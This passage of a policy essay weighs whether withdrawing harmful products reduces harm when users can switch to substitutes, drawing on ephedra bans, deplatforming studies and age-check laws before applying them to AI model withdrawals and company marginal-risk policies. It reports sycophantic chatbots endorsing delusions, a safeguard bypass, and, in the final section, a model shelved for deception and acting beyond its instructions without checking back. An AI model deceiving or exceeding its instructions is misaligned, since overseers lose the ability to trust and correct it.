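| Warning letters | 31 | 9 | 5 | 3, according to their labels |

Of the products found on sale, 56% to 75% contained a prohibited drug. Those containing one made up 7% of the products at the start after the recalls, 43% after the notices and 16% after the letters. The supplement industry's trade association made a related complaint that the journal had exaggerated the extent of the 2014 study's findings, though it added that even one unsafe product was too many (CRN, 2014).

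The lower figures are too optimistic, however. The recall study could miss a product if its maker renamed it or sold it through Amazon, so the true share of recalled products that survived in some form is probably above 7%, but nobody knows by how much.

Newer tests have found more variants. *Nine prohibited stimulants found in sports and weight loss supplements* (2021) reports on 17 brands that listed a stimulant called deterenol. Eight contained at least two prohibited stimulants, and two contained four. One ingredient's safety record would be little help in judging such a mixture. *Presence and Quantity of Botanical Ingredients With Purported Performance-Enhancing Properties* reports that 7 of 57 sports supplements contained prohibited ingredients, including a relative of DMAA that no country has ever approved as a drug.

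### Whether total harm fell

These tests show that suppliers adapted, but they do not measure how many people took the new products or became ill. Before the ban, industry groups said 12 million people had used ephedra. If 1 million people had used equally toxic replacements, harm would have fallen by about 92%, but laboratories would still have found stimulants in many products. If the replacements had been more than 12 times as toxic, those 1 million users would have suffered more total harm than the original 12 million.

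Some alternatives do seem more likely than ephedra to cause serious harm when someone reacts badly. In poison centre data from 2000 to 2012, 28.2% of reports about yohimbe, a bark extract that remained legal, had serious outcomes, compared with 16.5% for ephedra (Healio, 2017). These figures don't measure the rate of harm per user, because nobody knows how many people took yohimbe without calling a poison centre.

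The same study found that reports about supplements of all kinds rose by 49% between 2005 and 2012. This rise does not show that harm moved from ephedra to its replacements. Kingston, Wong and Khan (2017), in *Comment on "An Increase in Dietary Supplement Exposures Reported to US Poison Control Centers"*, noted that 36% of the reports concerned homeopathic products and that many calls came from parents whose child had no symptoms. They also objected that the "serious" category included moderate effects such as hives, and that nobody had compared the reports with sales. Wong works for the supplement industry's trade association, but these objections are sound.

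Emergency department records are more useful because a doctor has judged that a supplement caused the problem. Geller and colleagues used records from 63 hospitals to estimate national totals for 2004 to 2013. Weight-loss products accounted for about 4,600 visits a year, not counting children who swallowed them unsupervised. Patients had palpitations, chest pain or a racing heart in 43% of the weight-loss cases. So people were still coming to hospital with the kind of symptoms ephedra caused, long after ephedra poisonings had become rare.

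But visits for weight-loss and energy products did not change significantly over the decade. If the replacements had gradually come to cause as much harm as ephedra once did, visits should have risen, so this is modest evidence against full replacement. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise, and the records begin in the year of the ban, so they provide no baseline from the peak of ephedra use.

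On balance, the ban probably reduced total harm, because the fall in ephedra poisonings was very large and no comparable rise has appeared elsewhere. The size of the net reduction is unknown. Three kinds of data would settle it:

- The number of people taking each stimulant every year, starting before 2002. Without it, Geller and colleagues could not calculate harm rates for any ingredient.
- Poisonings and emergency visits for all stimulant supplements together, so that a patient who changed products stays in the count.
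- Blood or urine tests from patients. Product names are a poor guide to what someone took. One Hydroxycut weight-loss product listed ten active ingredients, none of which were among the three in another Hydroxycut product.

With these data, researchers could compare states where ephedra had been popular with states where it had not, as others did for OxyContin. If the replacements cancelled the ban's benefit, total stimulant poisonings should have fallen no faster in the states where ephedra had been popular than in the others.

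### Banning a product or a harmful property

US supplement law has both narrow and broad rules. A recall covers one named product, and a maker can avoid it by changing the label. The ephedra ban covered an ingredient in every brand, so makers couldn't avoid it by relabelling the same pills, but other stimulants remained available. Under the broadest rule, a supplement is illegal if it presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury", whatever it contains.

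In principle, that last rule covers every variant. *ISSN exercise & sports nutrition review update* says the FDA does not have to prove that anyone has been harmed, but Stephen Barrett, a retired psychiatrist who runs the website Quackwatch, told Emery that the law prevents the FDA from banning a herbal product without proof of deaths or serious injuries. The review is right about the law's wording, but Barrett's complaint fits what happened with BMPEA. When reporters asked about it, the FDA said the available information did not identify a specific safety concern. Nobody had studied BMPEA in humans, so there was little information to review. When the regulator has to prove the risk, an untested variant is harder to ban than one with a record of harm.

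Barrett would make companies prove that products are safe and effective before selling them. A new variant would then be illegal until someone had tested it. The rule would also delay harmless products, and more than 55,000 supplements were on sale in 2012. There would still be disputes over definitions. In *Study finds supplements with dodgy ingredients still for sale* (NutraIngredients, 2022), a trade association representative said that some illicit substances might be in "a legal no-man's land", as neither supplements nor drugs.

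The same choice arises with AI. An order naming GPT-4o would not cover another company's model trained to flatter users in the same way. A rule against chatbots that endorse delusions would cover both, but someone would have to choose a test and decide what failure rate is too high. The choice of test matters because a model can do well on one and badly on another, as GPT-5.4 did on delusions and child safety. The EU's nudification ban covers a property that is easier to define, because an image either shows an identifiable person undressed or does not.

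A regulator can test a new chatbot for a property by running thousands of simulated conversations before anyone uses it, whereas finding out whether a stimulant causes heart attacks means giving it to people. But unlike a chemical in a sealed bottle, a chatbot can change after the test. Its provider can alter it overnight, so a model that passed in August may need testing again in October.

The two markets also differ in what customers want. People who took ephedra mostly wanted energy or weight loss, and another stimulant might work as well. Many users who were attached to GPT-4o wanted that particular model, so a close variant may not satisfy them. Variants are more likely to succeed where people want a general function, such as uncensored role-play.

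A provider can apply the broader standard to its own products without a law. After withdrawing a model, it can test the successor for the behaviour that caused the harm. It should run the same test before restoring an older version, since the GPT-4o version that OpenAI went back to in April 2025 was still sycophantic.

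## What bans on online communities and accounts show

Researchers who study supplements rarely know who switched from one product to another. Moves between online communities are easier to trace, because posts carry usernames and dates, and some people let market research companies track which sites they visit. These records show what happens after deplatforming, which means removing a person, group or whole service from the platform or hosting company it depends on.

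Some studies found that a ban sharply reduced hate speech, while others found that the people affected moved elsewhere and became more extreme. Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating three outcomes as one: how many people move, how they behave afterwards, and how many others they still reach.

### How many people move

Reddit consists of forums on particular subjects. In 2015 it closed r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum, but let members keep their accounts. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) followed 22,211 members of r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 members of r/CoonTown, and paired each with a similar user of other forums.

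After the closures, 21.2% of the r/fatpeoplehate members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10.5% of the users paired with them. For r/CoonTown the gap was smaller (19.3% against 15.7%), but more of its members had deleted their accounts (21.3% against 13.4%). If no account was counted as both inactive and deleted, the closures drove about 11.5% of each group off Reddit. Chandrasekharan and colleagues did not track these users on other sites, and they warned that the behaviour might have moved there.

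A much larger ban followed in June 2020, when Reddit closed about 2,000 forums on one day. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, identified 189,000 people who had commented in the 112 largest of these forums earlier that year. They found that these users did not leave Reddit in large numbers, and that the most active members wrote about 10% more comments elsewhere on Reddit than they would have without the ban. About 93% of the 189,000 had already commented in other Reddit forums, so they had other reasons to stay.

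Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with conspiracy theorists and the far right, on 11 January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. Parler stayed offline until 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used two panels of Americans whose browsing Nielsen tracked, 76,677 on computers and 36,028 on phones. It used a difference-in-differences design to compare 344 people who had used Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe sites instead.

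| Change in the chance of a visit on a given day | Computers | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe sites (95% interval) | +10.9 points (5.9 to 15.9) | +15.9 points (10.2 to 21.7) |

The net change across all fringe sites, including Parler, was small and not statistically significant. On this measure, displacement roughly cancelled the effect of the closure. The data cover visits as well as posts, so they include people who read without posting, whom most studies of deplatforming miss. But they do not show what people read on the other sites, and a sample of 344 people over a few weeks of political turmoil is limited evidence for a general rule.

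The difference from Reddit is probably due to where users could still go. Reddit's users lost one forum on a site they also used for other things, while Parler's users lost the whole service and already had Gab, Rumble and Telegram open to them.

A service can also survive by changing suppliers. Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members organise harassment, and some of their targets have killed themselves. In autumn 2022, after a public campaign, several internet companies stopped protecting the forum from attacks or carrying its traffic. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson had been collecting its posts for years, so they could track each interruption (*No Easy Way Out*, 2023).

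When Kiwi Farms went down, members moved quickly to its channels on the messaging service Telegram, but they returned just as quickly when the forum came back. Posts on its main rival, Lolcow Farm, did not increase significantly. By the end of 2022, activity on Kiwi Farms was about half what it had been. It later returned to its earlier level, before the forum moved mainly to the dark web in mid-2023.

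Vu and colleagues also report that about 87% of casual members left, compared with half of the core members. The 87% probably overstates the disruption's effect, because the 52,430 casual members include everyone outside the core who had posted since 2013, and many of them must have stopped years before the disruption. The halving of daily activity is a better measure of its effect.

### Why a smaller group can look more extreme

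The number of users can be misleading when a few members write most of the posts. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting there. Leading members of both forums set up websites to replace them. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, collected posts from the 120 days before and after each move. The table gives their totals and the posts per user calculated from those totals.

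| | r/The_Donald, before | After the move | r/Incels, before | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who posted | 80,002 | 38,510 | 18,088 | 2,270 |
| Posts | 2.95 million | 2.67 million | 358,000 | 411,000 |
| Posts per user | 37 | 69 | 20 | 181 |

The Trump forum lost about half its users but only a tenth of its posts. The incel forum lost 87% of its users but had 15% more posts.

The paper's own estimates of the fall in posting are much larger, at 55% for r/The_Donald and 73% for r/Incels. These figures measure the sudden drop at the time of the move, relative to the earlier daily average. Both communities grew again afterwards. Much of the Trump forum's recovery came from a burst of posting set off by the protests after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020.

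Whether the ban on the incel forum looks like a success depends on the baseline. The forum had been growing fast on Reddit, and if that growth had continued in a straight line, members would have written about 720,000 posts in the next four months. Compared with that projection, the ban cut posting by more than 40%, even though the total number of posts rose. But few forums grow in a straight line for long, so the true effect could be much smaller.

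A group can become smaller and more extreme while doing less harm overall. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members who each write 10 harmful posts a month, or 10,000 in total. After a ban, half of them move to a new site and the rest stop posting. Those who move each write 15 harmful posts a month, 50% more than before. The total is then 500 × 15 = 7,500, a fall of 25%. For the total to return to 10,000, those who moved would have to write 20 harmful posts a month each, twice as many as before the ban.

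The same figures can arise without anyone changing their behaviour. Suppose half the members had always written 15 harmful posts a month and the other half 5. If only the first half moves and keeps posting at the same rate, the average rises from 10 to 15 and the total falls to 7,500. A researcher who sees only the two averages cannot tell this selection effect from radicalisation.

The new sites had more posts per user because the people who moved were already heavy posters, not because they posted more after moving. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found 8,651 usernames that appeared on both r/The_Donald and its replacement, and 286 that appeared on both incel forums. On Reddit, these people had posted far more than other members, averaging 127 posts on r/The_Donald and 320 on r/Incels. After the move, their posting fell on geometric average by about 43% for the r/The_Donald group and 31% for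 the r/Incels group.

Among the people matched on both Trump forums, the share of posts that an automated classifier rated as toxic rose by about 32%. Selection cannot explain this rise, because the comparison follows the same people. For the incel forum, the rise was about 10% and not statistically significant. Combining the Trump forum's rise in toxicity with its fall in posts per person gives about a quarter fewer toxic posts per person than before. This figure is rough because the toxicity estimate leaves out anyone who had no toxic posts on one of the two sites.

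Results from other sites vary too. Ali and colleagues (2021) studied people who joined Gab, a site with looser rules, after Twitter or Reddit had suspended them. According to Vu and colleagues' summary, these people were more toxic there. In their Parler paper, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues list this research among studies that found less harm overall but more harm from the users who stayed active.

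*The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (2023) found that toxicity did not rise substantially with greater use of Gettr, another alternative to Twitter. People who used both sites were more toxic on Twitter, where they could argue with political opponents. People whom Twitter had banned differed from this group only in how active they were on Gettr and how long they stayed.

The destination's rules also seem to affect how much harm occurs there. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that toxicity on Parler fell after the site tightened its guidelines, although users shared more links to questionable sources. Some users may have left for Gab or Telegram, which would lower Parler's average toxicity even if no one's behaviour changed. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a destination's harm rate as fixed.

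### Changes among people who stay

Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that after Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown in 2015, members who stayed on the site cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. They measured this with lists of words typical of the two forums, after removing harmless terms by hand. With the longer, unchecked lists, the fall was 82% for r/fatpeoplehate members but 59% for r/CoonTown members. Forums that received many of these members showed no significant change in hate speech.

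Di Lizia and Shevchenko point out that the earlier study included posts in the banned forums, which explains part of the 80% drop. When Reddit closed a forum, everything its members would have written there disappeared from the count, even if they kept writing exactly as before elsewhere.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko left out the banned forums and found about 20% fewer slurs in the comments that affected users wrote elsewhere. The drop held when they compared people within the same discussion, so a move to politer forums does not fully explain it. The two studies cover different bans and different words, so method explains only part of the gap between 80% and 20%. But 20% is the better estimate of how much people changed, while 80% is closer to the benefit to Reddit as a whole.

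A ban can also provoke the people who remain. Twitter removed some 70,000 accounts after the Capitol attack. In *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, Buntain and Snegovaya (2025) tracked 1,778 accounts whose owners had answered a political survey. Immediately after the removals, these accounts shared news from more partisan sources, but over the following year they drifted back towards the centre. Similar Reddit accounts did not follow this pattern, which suggests that the news of the period alone was not the cause.

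By April 2022, however, 443 of the 1,778 accounts were gone or had stopped posting, and conservatives were more likely to be among them. Some of the apparent moderation may therefore have occurred because less moderate people left. Checking after one week would have led a researcher to conclude that the removals backfired, but checking only after a year might have overstated their moderating effect.

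### How many others they still reach

Hate groups and conspiracy theorists want an audience as well as a place to talk. A person who moves to a small site and posts twice as much may still reach far fewer people.

Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, studied six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. They tracked 26,359 people who had seen or responded to those members' posts but kept their own accounts. Because the removals happened on different dates, the researchers could compare audiences that had already lost their leaders with those that had not.

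On average, people saw nearly 0.5 fewer hateful posts per day, a drop of about 10% from 4.9. They saw less hateful content from others as well as from the removed members. The quarter who had followed the leaders most closely saw and wrote more hateful content at first, but within two months they had dropped below their earlier level.

Both researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and measured hate with the company's own classifier. More importantly, they could see activity only on Facebook. They argue that the closest followers would have cut their Facebook activity immediately if they had been able to reach the group elsewhere. But people can use two sites at once, and the followers' activity could also have fallen later because they took a few weeks to find where the group had moved. The study is good evidence that the wider audience saw less hate on Facebook, but weak evidence about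 where the most committed followers went.

Twitter's removal of accounts after the Capitol attack had a similar effect on users who were not removed. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe and colleagues, 2024) is based on a panel of more than 500,000 active users. Removing the accounts reduced misinformation directly, and people who had followed them also shared less of it. Other habitual sharers of misinformation left Twitter voluntarily. The number of panel members sharing material from QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy movement, dropped from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks.

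McCabe and colleagues could not reliably estimate how much of the fall in misinformation on Twitter the removals caused, because so much else happened that week. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who led the Parler study, called the research strong but said that a rise in misinformation on other platforms might have offset the fall (Miller and Hendrix, 2024, *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*).

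*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that influencers received less attention across the internet after being banned. Influencers depend on reaching people who are not looking for them, and a small site has few such people.

Both communities also reached fewer new people after they moved from Reddit to separate websites. Using a fitted model, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimate that the number of newcomers a day fell from about 215 to about 137 for the Trump forum and from about 225 to about 10 for the incel forum. They think the main reason is that people could easily come across a forum on Reddit but had to go looking for a separate website.

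Publicity can attract visitors, at least for a while. The day after Kiwi Farms lost its main protection service, visits to its web addresses doubled, and searches for its name rose about sevenfold at their peak. About 1,500 apparently new members had posted on the forum by the end of the year. For their first two weeks, their posts scored about 2 to 2.5 times higher for toxicity than before, but the scores later fell to the same level as everyone else's.

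Reducing a group's reach does not always reduce the harm it does, because a harassment campaign needs only a few determined people. Losing half its audience is a serious setback for a group that recruits strangers, but it may make little difference to one that already has its victim's address. Vu and colleagues had no data on whether victims suffered less after half the activity on Kiwi Farms disappeared.

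### Age checks on pornography sites

Like Character.AI's age limit, laws that require pornography sites to check ages are meant to exclude minors without affecting adults. Louisiana's law, the first in the United States, took effect on 1 January 2023. By January 2026, 25 states had such laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The Supreme Court upheld Texas's law in June 2025.

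Some sites withdrew instead of checking ages. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Aylo, which runs Pornhub, blocked its sites in several of these states. Adults lost access along with children, much as everyone lost access to Fable 5 because of an order about foreign nationals.

Researchers cannot see who visits which site, but they can use search data as a substitute. If searches in a state fall for a site that obeys its age-check law and rise for a site that ignores it, some people have probably moved to the second site. A rise in searches for VPNs suggests that others want to keep using the original site. Comparing the state with others that have no such law helps to separate the law's effect from national trends.

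Counting these two kinds of search together as "evasion" would hide the different harms they point to. Someone who uses a VPN to reach the original site still has whatever safeguards it offers apart from the age check, while someone who moves to a site that ignores the law may also lose protections against illegal or non-consensual material.

Percentage changes in searches are easy to misread because public search tools often show relative popularity rather than actual numbers. Suppose searches for a large site fall by 50%, from 1 million to 500,000, and searches for a small rival rise by 50%, from 100,000 to 150,000. Although the percentages match, the rival gained only one search for every ten that the large site lost.

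Even actual search counts would not show how many people moved, because regular visitors may type an address directly, a single search for a VPN can lead to years of use, and news reports about a law make people curious. Search data also does not distinguish a 15-year-old from an adult who does not want to upload an identity document. If most of the people who moved were adults, the law might still be protecting the children it was written for.

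A similar check would work for an AI withdrawal limited to one country. Researchers could compare searches for known imitators there with searches in neighbouring countries. If the withdrawal were worldwide, they would have no unaffected country for comparison and would have to rely on the change over time.

### What carries over to AI

Much of the shrinkage in online communities comes from network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it. When members scatter over several sites, each site has fewer people to talk to, and some give up. Waltenberger and colleagues cite research on academics who left Twitter for Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, and then went back because they lacked a suitable alternative.

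A move is more likely to last when people can take their contacts with them. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) studied academics who moved from Twitter to Bluesky, a similar service. Those who found on their first day the people they used to follow stayed longer and posted more. In *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern among Reddit users who moved to Voat, a near-copy of Reddit with few rules. Members of GreatAwakening, a QAnon forum, were much more likely than others to rebuild their old network there.

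Unlike a forum, a chatbot works as well for one person as for a million, so someone who moves to an imitator loses nothing if nobody else does. A provider should therefore not assume that half of the people who try an imitator will drift away, as many members of banned forums did. Those who do leave will do so because the imitator is worse, costs too much or does not feel like the companion they lost.

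The company running the imitator needs enough customers to cover its costs. But a wrapper service pays for its model mostly according to use, so it can survive with few customers. Users can also help each other find replacements, as Soulmate's users could on their online forum. If that forum had closed along with the app, fewer people might have found a replacement.

The loss of easy discovery seems more likely to carry over to AI models. A mainstream chatbot reaches people who were not looking for anything harmful, just as Reddit's forums reached people who were browsing. People have to search for an imitator that is not in a major app store, as they do for the Civitai models that users copied to Hugging Face under generic names. This should protect future users in particular. The incel forum went from 225 newcomers a day to 10, which shows how large the effect can be, although an imitator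 that can buy advertisements will lose fewer newcomers.

The size of the audience matters less when chatbots harm their own users. A conversation that feeds a delusion does harm in private, so a ban can't reduce the harm by removing an audience. The audience still matters when people use AI to humiliate others, as many did with Grok's image edits.

Selection is as much a problem for model withdrawals as for bans, and it can badly distort a comparison between an old model and an imitator. In the second invented chatbot example, attached users were 5% of the old model's users but about half of those who moved to the imitator. The imitator's users would suffer about 208 harmful events per 1,000 users a year, compared with 9.9 on the old model. The imitator would look 21 times as dangerous, although it makes any given person only 2.5 times as likely to come to harm. A provider that used 21 in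 its calculation would wrongly conclude that almost any withdrawal backfires.

The remedy is to follow the same people, as researchers did with Reddit users by matching usernames. Chatbot conversations are private, so a provider would need volunteers to agree, before the withdrawal, to report which services they use afterward. Posts about moving are no substitute for this. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026), which examined Voat after several of Reddit's interventions, found that talk about moving to the new site did not always match activity there. The #keep4o posts have the same weakness.

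## Weighing the argument that someone else will supply it

A provider can defend keeping a harmful model on the ground that its users would only get the same thing from somebody less careful. The evidence on medicines and online communities shows that this can happen. In full, the argument runs:

1. Other suppliers offer the same thing, or soon will.
2. Their safeguards are weaker.
3. Users who lose the model will move to them.
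4. Withdrawing the model therefore does not reduce harm.

Withdrawing the model fails to reduce harm only if the share of users who move to a rival reaches the break-even share, which falls as the rival gets more harmful. Anyone making the argument therefore needs to give figures for the share who would move and for the harm ratio between the rival and the withdrawn model, not just say that worse services exist and that some users will find them.

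### How long rivals need

Some models are dangerous because of a skill that only the most capable models have, such as finding flaws in software. Withdrawing such a model deprives its users of that skill until another supplier offers it, though a rival may already sell a similar closed model. Open-weight models take longer to catch up, and several groups have measured the delay.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, because the gap grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight release.

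Other estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*; the UK's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*; the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI; and the forum post *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks.

| Source | What it compares | How far open-weight models lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
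| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

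The CAISI rows are calculated from the release dates of the closed models that the centre judged similar to GLM-5.2. They put cybersecurity ahead of general ability, whereas the figures from Raschka and Epoch AI suggest the opposite. The longer lag on private benchmarks may mean developers tune their models to tests they can see. Because the figures disagree this much, a provider should test the leading open-weight models on the harmful task itself rather than rely on a general figure. The lag in cybersecurity seems to be shrinking, since AISI measured 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

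The lag before an open-weight model matches a closed one is measured from the closed model's release, so an early withdrawal gains the most time. If the lag is six months and a provider withdraws a model two months after launch, about four months remain before an open-weight model can match it. Withdrawing the model after six months gains no time.

Those months can be worth having, because software makers who get a stronger model first can repair some flaws before attackers have an equally strong one. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. That finding shows why a head start is useful, but also how much damage an open-weight model can already do.

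The lag is of little use for judging companion chatbots. Many models could match GPT-4o's general ability by the time OpenAI retired it, but users attached to it wanted that particular model. In a case like this, a provider can't learn from capability benchmarks whether "the same thing" is available, and has to ask the users.

### Whether rivals are less safe and users follow them

Tests of GLM-5.2 support the claim about weaker safeguards. CAISI found that the model would help develop software attacks and that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in the comparison. The non-profit SaferAI found that it refused none of the risky cybersecurity and biology tasks in its test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 might resist attempts to bypass its safeguards better than the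 other Chinese open-weight models it tested, but this resistance is of limited value because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

For other users and other harms, some rivals are safer. In the tests with simulated psychosis, for example, Claude was safer than GPT-4o. A provider that compares its model only with the worst service on the market assumes that all its users will switch to that service.

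The evidence on whether users move is just as mixed. Only 8% of the developers who replaced a retired model switched providers, but Parler's users seem to have made up nearly all their lost visits on other fringe sites. The argument is therefore weak when the withdrawn model is a general assistant with a good successor. It is stronger where people want the harmful output itself or where a determined minority suffers most of the harm.

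The argument also tacitly assumes that rivals will behave the same way whatever the provider does, but AI companies do copy each other's safety practices. OpenAI acknowledged in footnotes to its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that its capability reports parallel Anthropic's and that a Meta document had informed its criteria. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that such voluntary policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. A withdrawal might likewise lead rivals to drop a feature, or legislators to ban it. It might also give rivals a chance to attract the provider's users, as when Nastia advertised to people who were losing GPT-4o. There is no good estimate of how often either happens.

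### Marginal risk in company policies

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could do with other available tools. The harm formula measures much the same thing, because it compares total harm with and without the model. Counting the alternatives is reasonable in itself, but people disagree about which ones belong in the baseline and who decides.

OpenAI addressed this in a section headed "Marginal risk". If another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

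The critics in Fortune (2025) focused on OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust" its requirements. In OpenAI's announcement of the policy, conditions immediately follow that statement. They are real constraints, but the last one only requires OpenAI to be better than a developer it already considers unsafe. If several companies adopted the same clause, the least careful developer could set the safety standard for all of them.

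OpenAI uses a firmer baseline elsewhere in the policy. It asks whether a model gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2026 cannot change the answer. OpenAI's advisers consider the risk from other companies' models later, when they judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

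The policy covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most of the withdrawals discussed so far would fall outside it. But a provider could apply the same reasoning to a companion chatbot, probably with much less scrutiny.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its original policy had committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that commitment with plans the company expects to carry out alone and recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. Its reason was that if one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made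 no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

The new policy has safeguards against misuse of the argument. Anthropic must say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it thinks they add little to the total. If it considers the industry-wide risk high but goes ahead partly because its models add little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the risk report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board. Version 3.4 of the policy kept these rules.

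Anthropic also kept some promises to delay, but made them depend on rivals. It will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if every competitor that will soon have one can make a strong case that its own models are safe and Anthropic cannot yet make an equally strong case. The policy contains no promise to wait in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

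Anthropic made a narrower version of the argument in its reply to the Fable 5 order. It described the reported bypass as little more than asking the model to fix the flaws in a particular codebase, and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that could already do this. Because this claim concerns one demonstration, outsiders with the details could check it. Even if it is correct, it does not settle how dangerous the bypass was. Fable 5 was more capable than older models, and the government's question was what else the same method might unlock. Anthropic had seen only one example when it called the bypass narrow.

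### What happens when every supplier cites the others

Two providers can each be right that withdrawing alone would prevent very little harm because most of its users would switch to the other, even if withdrawing together would prevent all of it. Suppose each has 1,000 users and a yearly harm rate of 10 events per 1,000 users, for a total of 20 harmful events a year. If either withdraws alone, 90% of its users move to the other and 10% stop, which prevents one event a year. If both withdraw and there is no third supplier, all 20 are prevented.

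Critics made this point about Anthropic's new policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a survey of the reactions, Zvi Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Other companies can use Anthropic's example as an excuse, and its reputation for caution makes that excuse particularly useful.

A second problem is that the baseline can rise step by step. Suppose existing tools cause 100 harmful events a year, and each provider regards an increase of up to 10% as acceptable. Five providers launch in turn, each adding 10% to the total it finds. The total reaches 161, although each provider measured an increase of only 10%. A limit of 25% above the original 100 would have ruled out the third launch, which brought the total to 133.

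A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's from 2021, prevents this, but over the years it may lead a provider to restrict something anyone can get anywhere, which inconveniences legitimate users and protects nobody. It seems sensible to report both the harm added to today's total and the harm added since a fixed date.

Finally, the company making the argument usually profits if the argument succeeds, because it keeps its customers. It also holds most of the data on what those customers would do if the model were withdrawn, so it can choose which of it to publish.

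None of this makes the argument false. Anyone who counted only OxyContin misuse, and not heroin use, would consider Purdue's new OxyContin pill a success. A provider that refuses to consider where its users will go could make the same mistake. It is better to demand evidence for a self-interested argument than to dismiss it. The provider should publish its estimates of the share of users who would move and the harm ratio, explain how it got them, and let someone with no financial stake check them. Anthropic already bars external reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company, though it requires external review only in some circumstances.

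The argument should also have a time limit. The risk that users would go somewhere worse may justify keeping a model for three months while the provider builds a better successor, but it is a poor reason to do nothing, since a provider that believes in this risk has every reason to work on the successor.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had exceeded its instructions without checking back.

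OpenAI had strong competition at the time. According to Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5.1 had been available since 1 September, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched its score five weeks after OpenAI's announcement. If the replacement argument is right, holding back would achieve nothing, because customers who wanted a more capable model would buy one elsewhere.

The argument that someone else will supply it fails here because the danger came from the model's defects. A customer who went to a rival would get similar abilities but not necessarily the same tendency to deceive or exceed instructions. Rivals' models have faults too, but OpenAI had no reason to assume they shared this tendency to the same degree.

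The case is only modest evidence that companies will resist competitive pressure. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Its customers therefore lost an upgrade rather than a product they relied on, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A model that takes unauthorised actions is also a commercial risk to the company selling it. A company would lose much more by withdrawing a popular model whose users like its harmful behaviour.

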